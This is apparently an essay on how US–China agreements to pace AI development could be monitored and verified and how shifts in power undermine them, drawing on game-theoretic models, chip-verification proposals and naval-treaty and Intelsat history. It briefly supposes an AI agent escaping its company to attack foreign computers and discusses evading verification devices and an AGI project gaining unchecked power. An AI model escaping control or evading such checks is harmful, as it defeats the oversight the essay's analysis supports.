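Experts surveyed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *How experts think AI will change the global balance of power* considered a US–China agreement the most likely route to broad, binding rules for AI. More than half also thought that a conflict between the two countries would fragment governance. An incident channel between the two governments could slightly reduce the risk of such a conflict. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, US officials could use the channel to explain what had happened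 before Beijing mistook the attack for an act of war.

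## How much monitoring does compliance need, and for how long does it work?

If neither the United States nor China will take the other's word that it has slowed down, a pause needs inspectors. They have to discover a breakout (a secret advance by one side) while the other still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much monitoring this takes and how the amount changes as a pause goes on. It extends Gan's earlier work on competing labs to two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind.

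### What a breakout is worth

In Gan's example, the two countries agree to halt capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. Each then decides whether to keep the agreement or break it in secret. Both have the same payoffs.

| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **It breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time** | 20% | 3.2 |
| **Both pause** | 10% | 2.5 |
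| **Both race** | 40% | 1.0 |
| **It waits while its rival advances** | 20% | 0.6 |

These figures come from simpler ones. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and sole control of the technology is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A successful breakout gives a country an 80% chance of the full 5, so its expected value is 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

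Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by advancing whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. With monitoring, a country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own research. The cheat then ends up in an open race and gets 1.0, less than the 2.5 it would get if both paused. The threat to restart is credible because the country that restarts gets 1.0 instead of the 0.6 it would get by waiting.

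### How much monitoring is enough

Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the rate at which inspectors would discover an ongoing breakout. If *m* is 0.05 per month, they have roughly a 5% chance of discovering it in any given month. The response window, *w*, is the number of months during which a discovery would still leave time to respond. The chance that a breakout stays hidden for the whole window is e<sup>−*mw*</sup>.

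Cheating is worth 3.2 if it stays hidden for that long and 1.0 if it doesn't. The compliance condition therefore holds when

3.2e<sup>−*mw*</sup> + 1.0(1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>) ≤ 2.5.

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides leaves 2.2e<sup>−*mw*</sup> ≤ 1.5. Taking logarithms then gives the least monitoring that deters:

*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/*w*, or about 0.383/*w*.

The monitoring a pause needs is ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]/*w*, where *T*, *C* and *R* are the payoffs from a successful breakout, cooperation and a race, and *w* is the length of the window. Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring needed.

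The participation condition limits how much monitoring the countries will pay for. Monitoring costs each country 27 per unit of *m*, whether or not anyone cheats. Since cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. In general, the ceiling is (*C* − *R*) divided by the unit cost.

At the start of the pause, the window for responding is 12 months, so deterrence requires 0.0319 findings a month, well below the ceiling. The required rate reaches the ceiling when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, the countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring they need.

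Compliance requires little monitoring at first. At a detection rate of 0.0319 per month, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout and would have only a 32% chance of discovering it within the window. That is enough to deter cheating because a cheater stands to gain 0.7 if undetected and lose 1.5 if caught.

Meeting both conditions makes a pause possible but doesn't guarantee one. If each country expects the other to cheat, both still race.

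### Why the window shrinks

The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. If the leader stops and the follower keeps going, the follower has less and less left to learn from the leader, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. Gan treats those 12 months as the time the leader has to respond.

During the pause, both countries keep building data centres to serve customers and do safety research. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, and research capacity doubles every year. A follower that broke out at month 24 would therefore have four times the research capacity it had at the start and catch up in less than half the time.

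| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Cost to each country | Value of cooperation after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| **6** | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| **12** | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so cooperation can no longer be supported from month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24, but both countries would refuse to pay for them. Nothing visible has changed by then, and the leader's best model is exactly as far ahead as it was on the first day. This problem therefore differs from the open shifts in power that the political scientist Robert Powell studied.

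How long cooperation remains supportable depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the countries need a window of only 3.45 months, and cooperation is supportable through month 31.8. After that, a follower couldn't catch up before the pause was due to end, so Gan's calculation no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.79 months, which they never have, so no agreement is possible even on the first day.

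Slow responses also bring the last workable date forward. If the leader needs one month to restart its research after a discovery, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two months, to month 10.9. The date also moves to month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six.

A treaty with a fixed detection standard could therefore fail without anyone noticing. Suppose it required inspectors to discover any breakout within a year, which is just fast enough at the start. A follower that broke out at month 12 would catch up in 8.61 months, so inspectors who discovered the breakout ten months after it began would meet the standard but be too late. Gan suggests tightening the standard over time or scheduling an earlier restart.

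Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. But the two governments in Plan A control the supply of new chips. If they stopped adding computing power altogether, the window in Gan's model would stop shrinking. They would have to give up some of the economic benefits of AI, which are part of what makes the plan attractive.

### Buying more time

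Shared safety work would also make the agreement last longer. In Gan's baseline, the follower's safety knowledge grows at half the leader's rate. Suppose the agreement required both countries to do safety research at the leader's rate, and inspectors verified it. In Gan's simulation, a 36-month pause would then carry a 1.6% chance of catastrophe instead of 2.3%, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the payoff table. Cooperation is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, which makes cheating less tempting and gives both countries more to spend on monitoring. The window they need falls to 5.44 months, and cooperation can be supported until month 25.5. Checking the safety research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement would still last longer than before if the unit cost rose by less than 27%.

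Better security at the leader's AI companies would also help. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3. Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost.

The leader can't get the same result by slowing down alone, because the follower overtakes it after 12 months if it pauses. Some domestic rules backfire in the simulation. When Gan leaves the follower out, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. When the follower is racing, the same ceiling raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader most when AI is most dangerous and lets the follower catch up at that point.

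Monitoring works for less time when the rivals are more alike. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is above the ceiling unless monitoring becomes cheaper. If the two countries are equally capable from the start, a breakout puts the cheat ahead immediately. No agreement can then work if a six-month lead is decisive, but one can last until month 12.4 if the lead has to be twelve months. Roussel and colleagues found that a pause is harder to agree on when one state is well ahead, but in Gan's model a gap makes the pause easier to police.

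### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and says no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so the 18.9 months are not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it requires only that computing power keeps growing while capabilities stay frozen.

The risks in the payoff table are also milder than those in Gan's own simulation, where a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level of danger, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research during the pause makes racing less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation can be sustained only from then until month 10.4. In a milder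 scenario, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little by pausing that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position when its rival overtakes the frozen frontier. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes that frontier, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches AI better than the top human experts first, in month 39.6. A breakout therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example to disable the leader's data centres.

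The model also leaves out false alarms, which would make joining less attractive.

### Deterring a government and preventing a breakout

The minimum monitoring needed to deter a breakout makes it a slightly worse bet than compliance. A government that attempted one anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. This figure is the same whatever the length of the window, because a shorter window requires proportionally more monitoring.

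Governments misjudge their interests, and parts of a government sometimes act without the rest. Suppose one country's leaders privately value a successful breakout at 4.0 instead of 3.2, with everything else unchanged. Deterring them on the first day would take 0.058 findings a month, slightly more than the ceiling. The other country would have no way of knowing this and might believe its monitoring was sufficient.

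Preventing breakouts costs far more than deterring them. Even if both countries funded the most monitoring they are willing to pay for, 0.0556 findings a month, a breakout on the first day would succeed 51% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take 0.192 findings a month, about three and a half times as many. Monitoring would have to cost less than a third as much before they would pay for that level.

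Two governments that want to avoid losing a race might reasonably settle for enough monitoring to deter cheating. But someone who thinks a single successful breakout could end in catastrophe should want much more monitoring than the compliance condition requires.

### When inspection is itself a threat

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat that cost as negligible compared with the cost of an arms race or a war, and argue that the main obstacle to an agreement is what inspectors learn. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but the inspecting state can also use what it learns to fight or arm more effectively. If no level of inspection is both revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other, the two sides make no agreement, even though both would gain from one.

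In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections posed no such danger, two states could always reach a deal by inspecting more, however tempting it was to cheat. The same is true in Gan's model if monitoring is free and the response window is longer than zero. Monitoring is therefore limited by its danger in the first model and by its cost in the second, and an AI agreement could run into either limit.

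In the most striking of Coe and Vaynman's cases, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to see his palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials misread the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and this contributed to the war in 2003.

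Some weapons are easier to limit because outsiders can watch them without permission. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. They failed to agree on aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, and only inspectors could tell which it was making. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed its shortage of military supplies, the "bareness of the cupboard" in the words of the First Lord of the Admiralty.

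AI is more like the aircraft than the battleships. A large data centre is easy to see, but the same chips can answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next. The building also holds secrets unrelated to compliance, such as the model's weights, the company's training methods and perhaps military work. By Gan's figures, each country is 0.64 better off on the first day than it would be in a race, after paying for monitoring. It would refuse to join if it expected inspectors to learn secrets worth more than that. The margin falls to 0.04 by month 18, when an agreement might survive very little exposure.

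War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* applies the same argument to AI and cites the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The numbers had no technical basis and reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year didn't cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

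Better design can sometimes ease the conflict. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but then realized it couldn't accept them on its own soil. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections instead. A sensor at a missile factory showed whether a departing missile was a banned type but revealed nothing about the design of the others. A neutral inspectorate could also keep each side's secrets from the other, although Iraq's experience shows why a state might not trust one.

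Vaynman's 2026 book examines when rivals accept intrusive inspections. Domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can create an opening for an agreement. States that had expected each other to cheat may then take a calculated risk on intensive verification, while states that already had an informal understanding tend to settle for light monitoring. The United States and China probably belong in the first group, so they would be seeking an agreement with intensive verification.

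### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks verification into several claims that a state would have to support: that its declared models came from the training it described and have the properties it says they have, that its known data centres did no other significant work, and that it has no hidden data centres or large scattered stocks of chips.

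| What to check | Possible methods | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Counting them on site, installing cameras, following them from the factory | Smuggling and secret production |
| **Data centres** | Accounting for chips' working hours, measuring power use, limiting the connections between groups of chips | Telling training apart from other work |
| **Training records** | Re-running a sample of the declared work | Finding a computer that both sides trust with the code |
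| **Models** | Testing them inside secure hardware | Proving that the tested model is the one in use |
| **People** | Interviews, whistleblower programmes, evaluators inside companies | Loyal staff may lie |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a violator might not need a single large building. Only a few companies make the chips, so inspectors can start counting there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a precedent in the chemical weapons treaty, whose inspectors monitor the ingredients for weapons as well as the weapons.

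Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are used for. A data centre could keep a register of its work and show that the chip-hours unaccounted for are too few to train a forbidden model. Inspectors would then repeat some of the declared work to see whether it gave the declared result. A cruder method is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but an external link just fast enough to carry a chatbot's answers. Training a large model across many such groups would be very inefficient. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

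Companies' staff are another source of information. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use now, but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The evaluators Amodei proposes placing inside companies could see more. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but Chinese rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role in a lab. An evaluator sent by a rival government would learn what the host country most wants to protect, so a treaty would more likely rely on domestic evaluators whose reports the rival could check in some other way.

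Hidden chips may be the hardest problem in the long run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that as violations require less computing power, finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to become infeasible. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a given model, so a stock of chips that was once too small to matter can become dangerous. Baker and colleagues analyse only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Falling computing requirements are a second reason why monitoring that was adequate when states signed an agreement may not remain so. Gan's model leaves them out and keeps the cost of a unit of monitoring constant throughout the pause. If hidden programmes became smaller and harder to find, that cost would rise and the agreement would end sooner.

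Much of the monitoring technology isn't ready. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three that depend on people and three that depend on devices in or around the chips. They think states could eventually be confident in the combination, but expect that violators could get around the devices until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart hope access can make up for immature technology, since inspectors who can walk into a data centre don't need a chip that reports its location. But Coe and Vaynman found that states are most reluctant to grant this kind of access. An agreement signed soon would have to rely on intrusive inspections, and governments that refused them might have to wait years for a less revealing method.

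### Chips that report and chips that refuse

*Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a technology that could let monitoring reveal less. Each AI chip would work alongside a small security processor inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove facts about the chip's work, such as that a training run stayed below a limit, without disclosing the model or the data.

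States could use such devices in two ways. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only report. A state can still break the rules, but the others will find out and can retaliate. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and changing the rules requires the digital signatures of all or most of the participating powers.

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one enforced by chips, even though chip enforcement sounds more secure. Their model sets the value of keeping an agreement at 1, and the value of losing a race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If winning is worth *U*, the chance of catastrophe in a race is *P*, and the first state to defect wins the race with probability *W*, then defecting is worth *U*(1 − *P*)*W*. With *U* at 1.5 and *P* at 10%, a state does better to comply as long as *W* is below 74%. If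 *U* is 2, the limit drops to 56%.

Whether the agreement holds therefore depends on how far ahead a cheat can get. Under a verification-based agreement, a state that discovers cheating can immediately use its own chips without restrictions, which keeps *W* fairly close to 50%. A ruleset makes cheating harder to attempt, but a state that gets around the restrictions gains more because its rival's chips are still restricted. If *W* is 60% under the verification-based agreement, defecting is worth 0.81 and the state complies; if *W* is 85% under the ruleset, defecting is worth 1.15 and the state cheats.

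Gan's results also support this. Removing restrictions from one's own chips delays restarting, and a two-month delay moves the end of Gan's example from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

One advantage of rulesets is that a state can't abandon one quickly, because it can't rewrite the rules alone, and replacing its chips with unrestricted ones would take long enough for others to notice. By contrast, if a verification-based agreement collapses, both sides can immediately use their huge stocks of unrestricted chips for everything the agreement prohibited, which could start a more dangerous race than the one they had avoided. In the model, this danger gives both sides another reason to comply, but that helps little if the agreement fails by accident.

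A ruleset would be less stable if a violation lasting a few hours could win the race, because no retaliation would be fast enough. Aarne and Petrie didn't find such a quick win plausible in 2025. A government that came to think it was possible would have to prevent violations instead of relying on deterrence. Someone worried about Gan's 68% would also want prevention.

Enforcement by chips gives governments new ways to threaten each other. The rules would need updating as AI changed, so the devices might stop working unless they received a new version every few months. If every major power had to sign each update, any of them could shut down the others' data centres by refusing. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some of the powers extend the existing rules without the rest. If one or two signatures were enough, a government could secretly approve an extension for itself while everyone else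 moved to stricter rules. Requiring a majority would make that harder, but with only three powers, two could make demands of the third by threatening not to sign.

Both kinds of agreement depend on devices that rival governments trust, and either side might suspect the other of building in a secret weakness. Aarne and Petrie propose that each bloc supply its own security processor for every chip, and that the chip work only when both processors agree. Inspectors could also take finished devices apart to look for tampering. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. That would be useful against a state that needed thousands of chips to train a forbidden model, but it would rarely catch a state that wanted to copy an existing model out of a protected data centre, which might need only one compromised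 device.

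## What happens when power and stakes shift during an arrangement?

Inspectors can show a government what its rival is doing now, but not what the rival will demand in five years if it has become much stronger. Fear of those future demands can cause an arrangement to fail even if nobody cheats and the inspectors miss nothing, because the side that expects to weaken may prefer to act while it still can.

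War harms both sides, so two states can usually find some division of what they dispute that would leave both better off than a war. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), argues that they sometimes fail to agree on one partly because they can't commit to keeping it. No higher authority can hold a state to a bargain, and a state that grows stronger will have reason to reopen it. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argues that large, rapid shifts in power create this commitment problem in several kinds of war, as well as in coups and long civil wars.

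### A bargain that both sides want but can't keep

Suppose two sides have to divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, and neither minds waiting. If they fight this year, the winner takes both prizes, but fighting destroys 10% of their value. The declining side has an 80% chance of winning a fight this year, so it can expect 0.8 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.44 from fighting.

To keep the peace, the rising side can offer at most all of this year's prize. Next year it will offer only what the declining side could then expect from fighting over the second prize. If the declining side's chance of winning will have dropped to 0.2, next year's share is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. Peace is worth at most 1.18 to the declining side, so it fights now. If its chance will have dropped only to 0.6, next year's share is 0.54, peace can be worth 1.54, and the two sides can avoid a fight. The declining side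 fights now if its later chance of winning is below about 0.49.

In the first case, both sides would do better than fighting if the rising side could bind itself to give up half of next year's prize. The rising side would get 0.5 instead of the 0.36 it expects from the fight, and the declining side would get 1.5 instead of 1.44. But both sides know in advance that the rising side wouldn't settle for 0.5 next year, because it could then expect 0.72 from a fight over that prize. Even if the declining side set next year's terms, it could hold out for only 0.28, for a total of 1.28, which is still less than the 1.44 it expects from fighting now.

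Under Powell's general rule, bargaining breaks down when power shifts more from one round to the next than the two sides save by not fighting. In the first case, the amount the rising side could get by force goes up by 0.36, while peace saves 0.2. If two very patient sides face each other indefinitely and a fight destroys 10% of everything at stake, bargaining breaks down when one side's chance of winning rises by more than about 11 percentage points in a single round. A shift of 50 points spread evenly over ten rounds is only 5 points per round, so it wouldn't cause a breakdown. Slowing a shift in power can therefore preserve a bargain even if the total shift is the same.

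Nobody in the example is lying or mistaken. Fearon stresses that the declining side "fears the peace it will have to accept", not a later attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised not to push too hard in the Balkans, where its ally Serbia threatened Austria-Hungary. But the promise would have been worthless, because Austria-Hungary would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy once Russia was stronger.

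Better monitoring doesn't solve the problem of shifting power, because the rising side breaks no rule by growing stronger. In a stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate if the other will. Fearon also thought it far-fetched that two states in this position would fail to cooperate if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk. If he is right, shifting power is a greater danger to an agreement between the United States and China than doubt about whether the other side will cooperate.

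### Companies, investors and governments

A fight between a developer and its host state would be a seizure, a long court case or a move abroad. Suppose a government could probably take control of a developer today, but expects the company to become too rich and too useful to the army to seize later. With the numbers in the first case, it would take control now. The damage from a seizure matters as much as the shift in power. If a seizure drove away the researchers and destroyed at least 29% of the company's value instead of 10%, the government would do better to wait. The threat of resignations will protect the company less as AI takes over more of the research, because the government would lose less when staff left.

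The company may believe that it, not the government, is losing power, since a host state can worsen the company's terms once the data centres are built. In that case the government has a reason to take control early, and the company has a reason to move its assets out of reach. These models by Fearon and Powell leave out this possibility because they assume that both sides agree about how power will shift.

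Investors who expect a developer to fund itself soon will want board seats or repayment before then. OpenAI's need for money instead grew far beyond what it was in 2019, which ended the company's profit cap.

Powell sees the same logic in domestic politics. A party that expects to lose office may shield its policies from its successors, even if this makes the policies less effective. For example, a government that distrusted its likely successor might write detailed technical limits for AI into a statute, where they would be hard to update.

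A war between nuclear powers could destroy far more than 10% of what is at stake, which makes preventive war less attractive. A cyberattack on a rival's data centres might destroy much less, so leaders who believed they could keep such an attack limited would be closer to the situation in the example.

The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It considers it more likely than not that a country which developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage, after which no other country could hold it to its earlier promises. The essay suggests two remedies, which are reliable lie detection that could show whether leaders intend to keep a treaty, and an AI model that could refuse to help its host country disempower others.

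Lie detection could at most show that a leader intends to keep a promise today. In five years, that leader may have strong reasons to break it or may have left office. A model that refused certain orders would be closer to a real commitment, but only if its owners couldn't retrain it. Rivals would need some way to verify that the owners couldn't, or some control over the retraining.

### When a project no longer needs anyone's consent

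An extreme shift would leave the declining side with no chance next year, so peace would be worth at most 1 to it. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, describes how the first project to build AGI might gain that much power and become a de facto world government.

Somebody has to decide whose instructions an AGI follows, and the obvious choice is the AGI project's governing board. If AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the board would control that too. The project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. Nobody could then force the project to share its power, though it might choose to.

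For now, a project depends on people who can refuse to help it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out that US developers rely on chips from Taiwan's TSMC and on chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. The United States could stop depending on either company if it built up its own chip industry or already owned enough chips. Other forms of dependence could end too.

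| Who can refuse | What they can withhold | What could make it matter less |
|---|---|---|
| **Investors** | Capital | Profits large enough to pay for the next data centre |
| **Staff** | Skill and knowledge | AI that does most of the research |
| **Allied suppliers** | Chips and chip-making machines | A domestic industry or a large stock of chips |
| **Host state** | Permission, electricity and ultimately the use of force | An army that relies on the project's AI |
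| **Rival states** | Trade, and restraint in using their weapons | A reliable defence against those weapons |

These changes probably wouldn't happen together. A company could stop needing investors years before it stopped needing its host state's permission. Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to end up governing the world, because the company's government starts with far more force, can watch what it does and can take the company over. A government project would face opposition only from other countries, which might threaten war or cut off chip-making parts. A coalition of governments that included the main chip-making countries would face even fewer checks.

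There are good reasons to doubt that any lead would be this sudden. Forethought itself says that bottlenecks might slow AI down, competitors might soon catch up and existing governments might cope, and that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated the progress would be. If the leading American developers are as close together as Amodei says, a lead would have to become decisive within months. Even a superintelligent planner would need factories, mines and power stations to replace an economy or equip an army, and rivals would see much of this being built. Fearon's more recent argument that AGI won't end mutual nuclear vulnerability also counts against a sudden takeover.

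However, states may act to prevent a rival's sudden lead even if they aren't certain it will happen. Suppose the declining side in the example thinks its later chance of winning will be either 0.2 or 0.6, with equal probability. Peace is worth at most 1.36 to it on average, so it still fights. It would keep the peace only if it thought the chance of dropping to 0.2 was below about 28%. A government could therefore start a conflict over a lead that would never have happened.

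Forethought recommends giving countries outside the project large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. The benefits are easier to provide, because the project can deliver some of them while it still needs other countries' cooperation.

### The gap in speed

Even a gradual shift is dangerous if the rules can't keep up with it. Bostrom argues that ordinary regulation will fall behind if AI quickly surpasses human ability, because officials need time to draft rules, check them and bring them into force. Many decisions will also involve unique or highly technical questions that no general rule could settle. He compares the task to a military campaign, which commanders in the field can't run by issuing regulations. The faster things move, the more the outcome will depend on the values and competence of whichever officials and executives hold key positions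 at the time.

Past negotiations support Gan's point about speed. The members of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, took four years to renegotiate its terms and bring the new ones into force. The pause in his main example becomes unworkable in less than two years.

Bostrom concludes that effective oversight may require unusually close contact between a developer and its government. This could mean regular meetings with a task force of technical experts and senior officials, government representatives inside the company, or a board that continuously monitors the company. He adds that shareholders may need extra protection if the government is this involved.

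Relying on officials' judgment lets an arrangement respond faster but makes it less durable. If a company trusts a particular official to use emergency powers fairly, that trust ends when the official leaves. A rival state has even less reason to rely on one person's discretion. An executive who works with the same few officials every week may also come to share their interests, and together they could hide information from shareholders and the legislature.

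Lawmakers can reduce the need for discretion by deciding some questions early, such as which test results will stop a training run and who runs the tests. For questions they can't foresee, they could let an official act immediately but make the order lapse after 60 days unless a court or legislature confirms it. A mandatory wait between generations of models also helps the law keep up, by slowing the technology down.

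### What happened to the naval treaties

In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* gives the ratio for the United States, Britain and Japan as 15:15:10. Japan's chief delegate, the naval minister Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a smaller fleet because the Americans would have to cut theirs, making the American fleet less of a threat in the Pacific.

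An arms race would have left Japan further behind, so Japan was in the position of the declining side. The United States limited the sources of its own future strength, which Fearon says a rising state can have reason to do. In the example, a rising side that held back enough to leave its rival a 50% chance next year would keep the peace and get 0.55, instead of the 0.36 it could expect from a fight.

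The bargain lasted for more than a decade. The 1922 treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. In 1930 the powers signed the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, in which they agreed not to start building replacement battleships between 1931 and 1936. The United States, Britain and Japan also accepted limits on their cruisers.

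Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, and naval officers who resented Japan's lower ratio under the 1922 treaty gained influence in Tokyo. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which expired two years later. It then walked out of talks on a replacement because the other powers refused it an equal fleet. The treaties had slowed the shift in naval power but had not changed what Japan's leaders wanted. A pacing agreement could fail in the same way after an election or a change of leader, even if both countries' AI were still at the agreed level.

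### How the United States gave up control of Intelsat

Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global satellite communications network. The United States could have built the network alone. Comsat, the private company that Congress had created for the purpose, ordered the first satellite before governments signed the agreement. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology.

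The first terms favoured the United States. It began with about 60% of the votes, and a cap on newcomers' combined share ensured it would always keep more than half. Comsat managed the system. On important questions, though, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. It also promised to negotiate permanent terms later.

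Those terms, which took effect in 1973, capped any member at 40% of the votes on the board and ended Comsat's management after six years. The United States could no longer block a decision without at least three other board members on its side, because a proposal could pass if all but three members backed it, however many votes those three had.

Intelsat therefore survived a large transfer of power from its strongest member, but its circumstances were unusually helpful. According to Forethought, all the parties expected the American lead to shrink. The United States, as the declining side, took most of its benefits early, like the side that receives the whole first year's prize. It wanted a quick success in the space race and a say in which type of satellite the network used, and after that it cared less about control. It also still needed other countries to reserve radio frequencies and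 to build ground stations or let others build them.

An AI project might have the opposite problem. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its lead to grow. Its partners would then be the declining side. They couldn't rely on a promise of more control later, so they would do better to ask for their share at the start.

### Terms that allow for change

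The simplest way to prepare for change is to set a date for new talks. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), which founded Intelsat, required a report on permanent terms by January 1969 and a conference within three months of it. This reassured the Europeans that their weak position in 1964 wouldn't permanently determine their influence. But the old terms, which benefited the Americans, stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so the Americans had little reason to hurry. The members missed the January 1970 target for the new terms by three years.

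If the old terms had lapsed, the pressure to settle would have fallen on whichever members needed the network most. A fixed date for renegotiation also encourages everyone to be as strong as possible when it arrives. Two states that planned to renegotiate an AI agreement in 2030 might both speed up AI development in 2029. A fixed date doesn't help the declining side in the first example either, because that side fights in anticipation of next year's negotiation.

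Intelsat avoided some negotiations by adjusting members' shares automatically. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), it recalculated the shares every March from what each member had paid to use the satellites over the previous six months. Votes broadly followed shares, so members whose use grew gained influence without having to demand it. The 40% cap stopped any one member from taking over just by using the satellites more.

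If a formula automatically sets members' votes, they have a reason to inflate whatever it measures. Intelsat based votes on members' use of its system, which they had to pay for, so inflating that use was expensive. In a joint AI project, votes based on computing power would reward the build-up that a pacing agreement is meant to control. Votes based on population could be worse, because a country might create huge numbers of digital citizens. Forethought therefore recommends fixed voting weights, though it acknowledges that these could eventually become very disproportionate. Members might then resent their weights, as Japan resented its fixed naval ratio.

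The naval powers also agreed in advance on conditions that would loosen their limits. The 1930 treaty allowed a country to exceed its limit on cruisers and smaller ships if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened its security, and the others could then build more in proportion. Without this clause, Britain might have had to choose between staying in the treaty and keeping up with France and Italy, which hadn't accepted those limits. But each country judged for itself whether it was threatened, so the clause was also a convenient excuse for building more ships.

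A further treaty in 1936 limited battleships' guns to 14 inches, or 16 if any of the 1922 signatories refused to accept the lower figure by April 1937. Japan, which hadn't signed the new treaty, refused, and the limit rose to 16 inches. In 1938 the members raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 tons to 45,000. The treaty survived, but Japan had led its members to loosen its limits.

The same risk arises when AI developers promise to relax their safeguards if a competitor relaxes its own. A treaty could reduce this risk by tying any change in its limits to a condition both sides can measure, such as an outside developer's model reaching a stated score on an agreed test. A neutral body could decide whether the condition has been met. The change could also be temporary, with the old limit returning unless the members voted otherwise.

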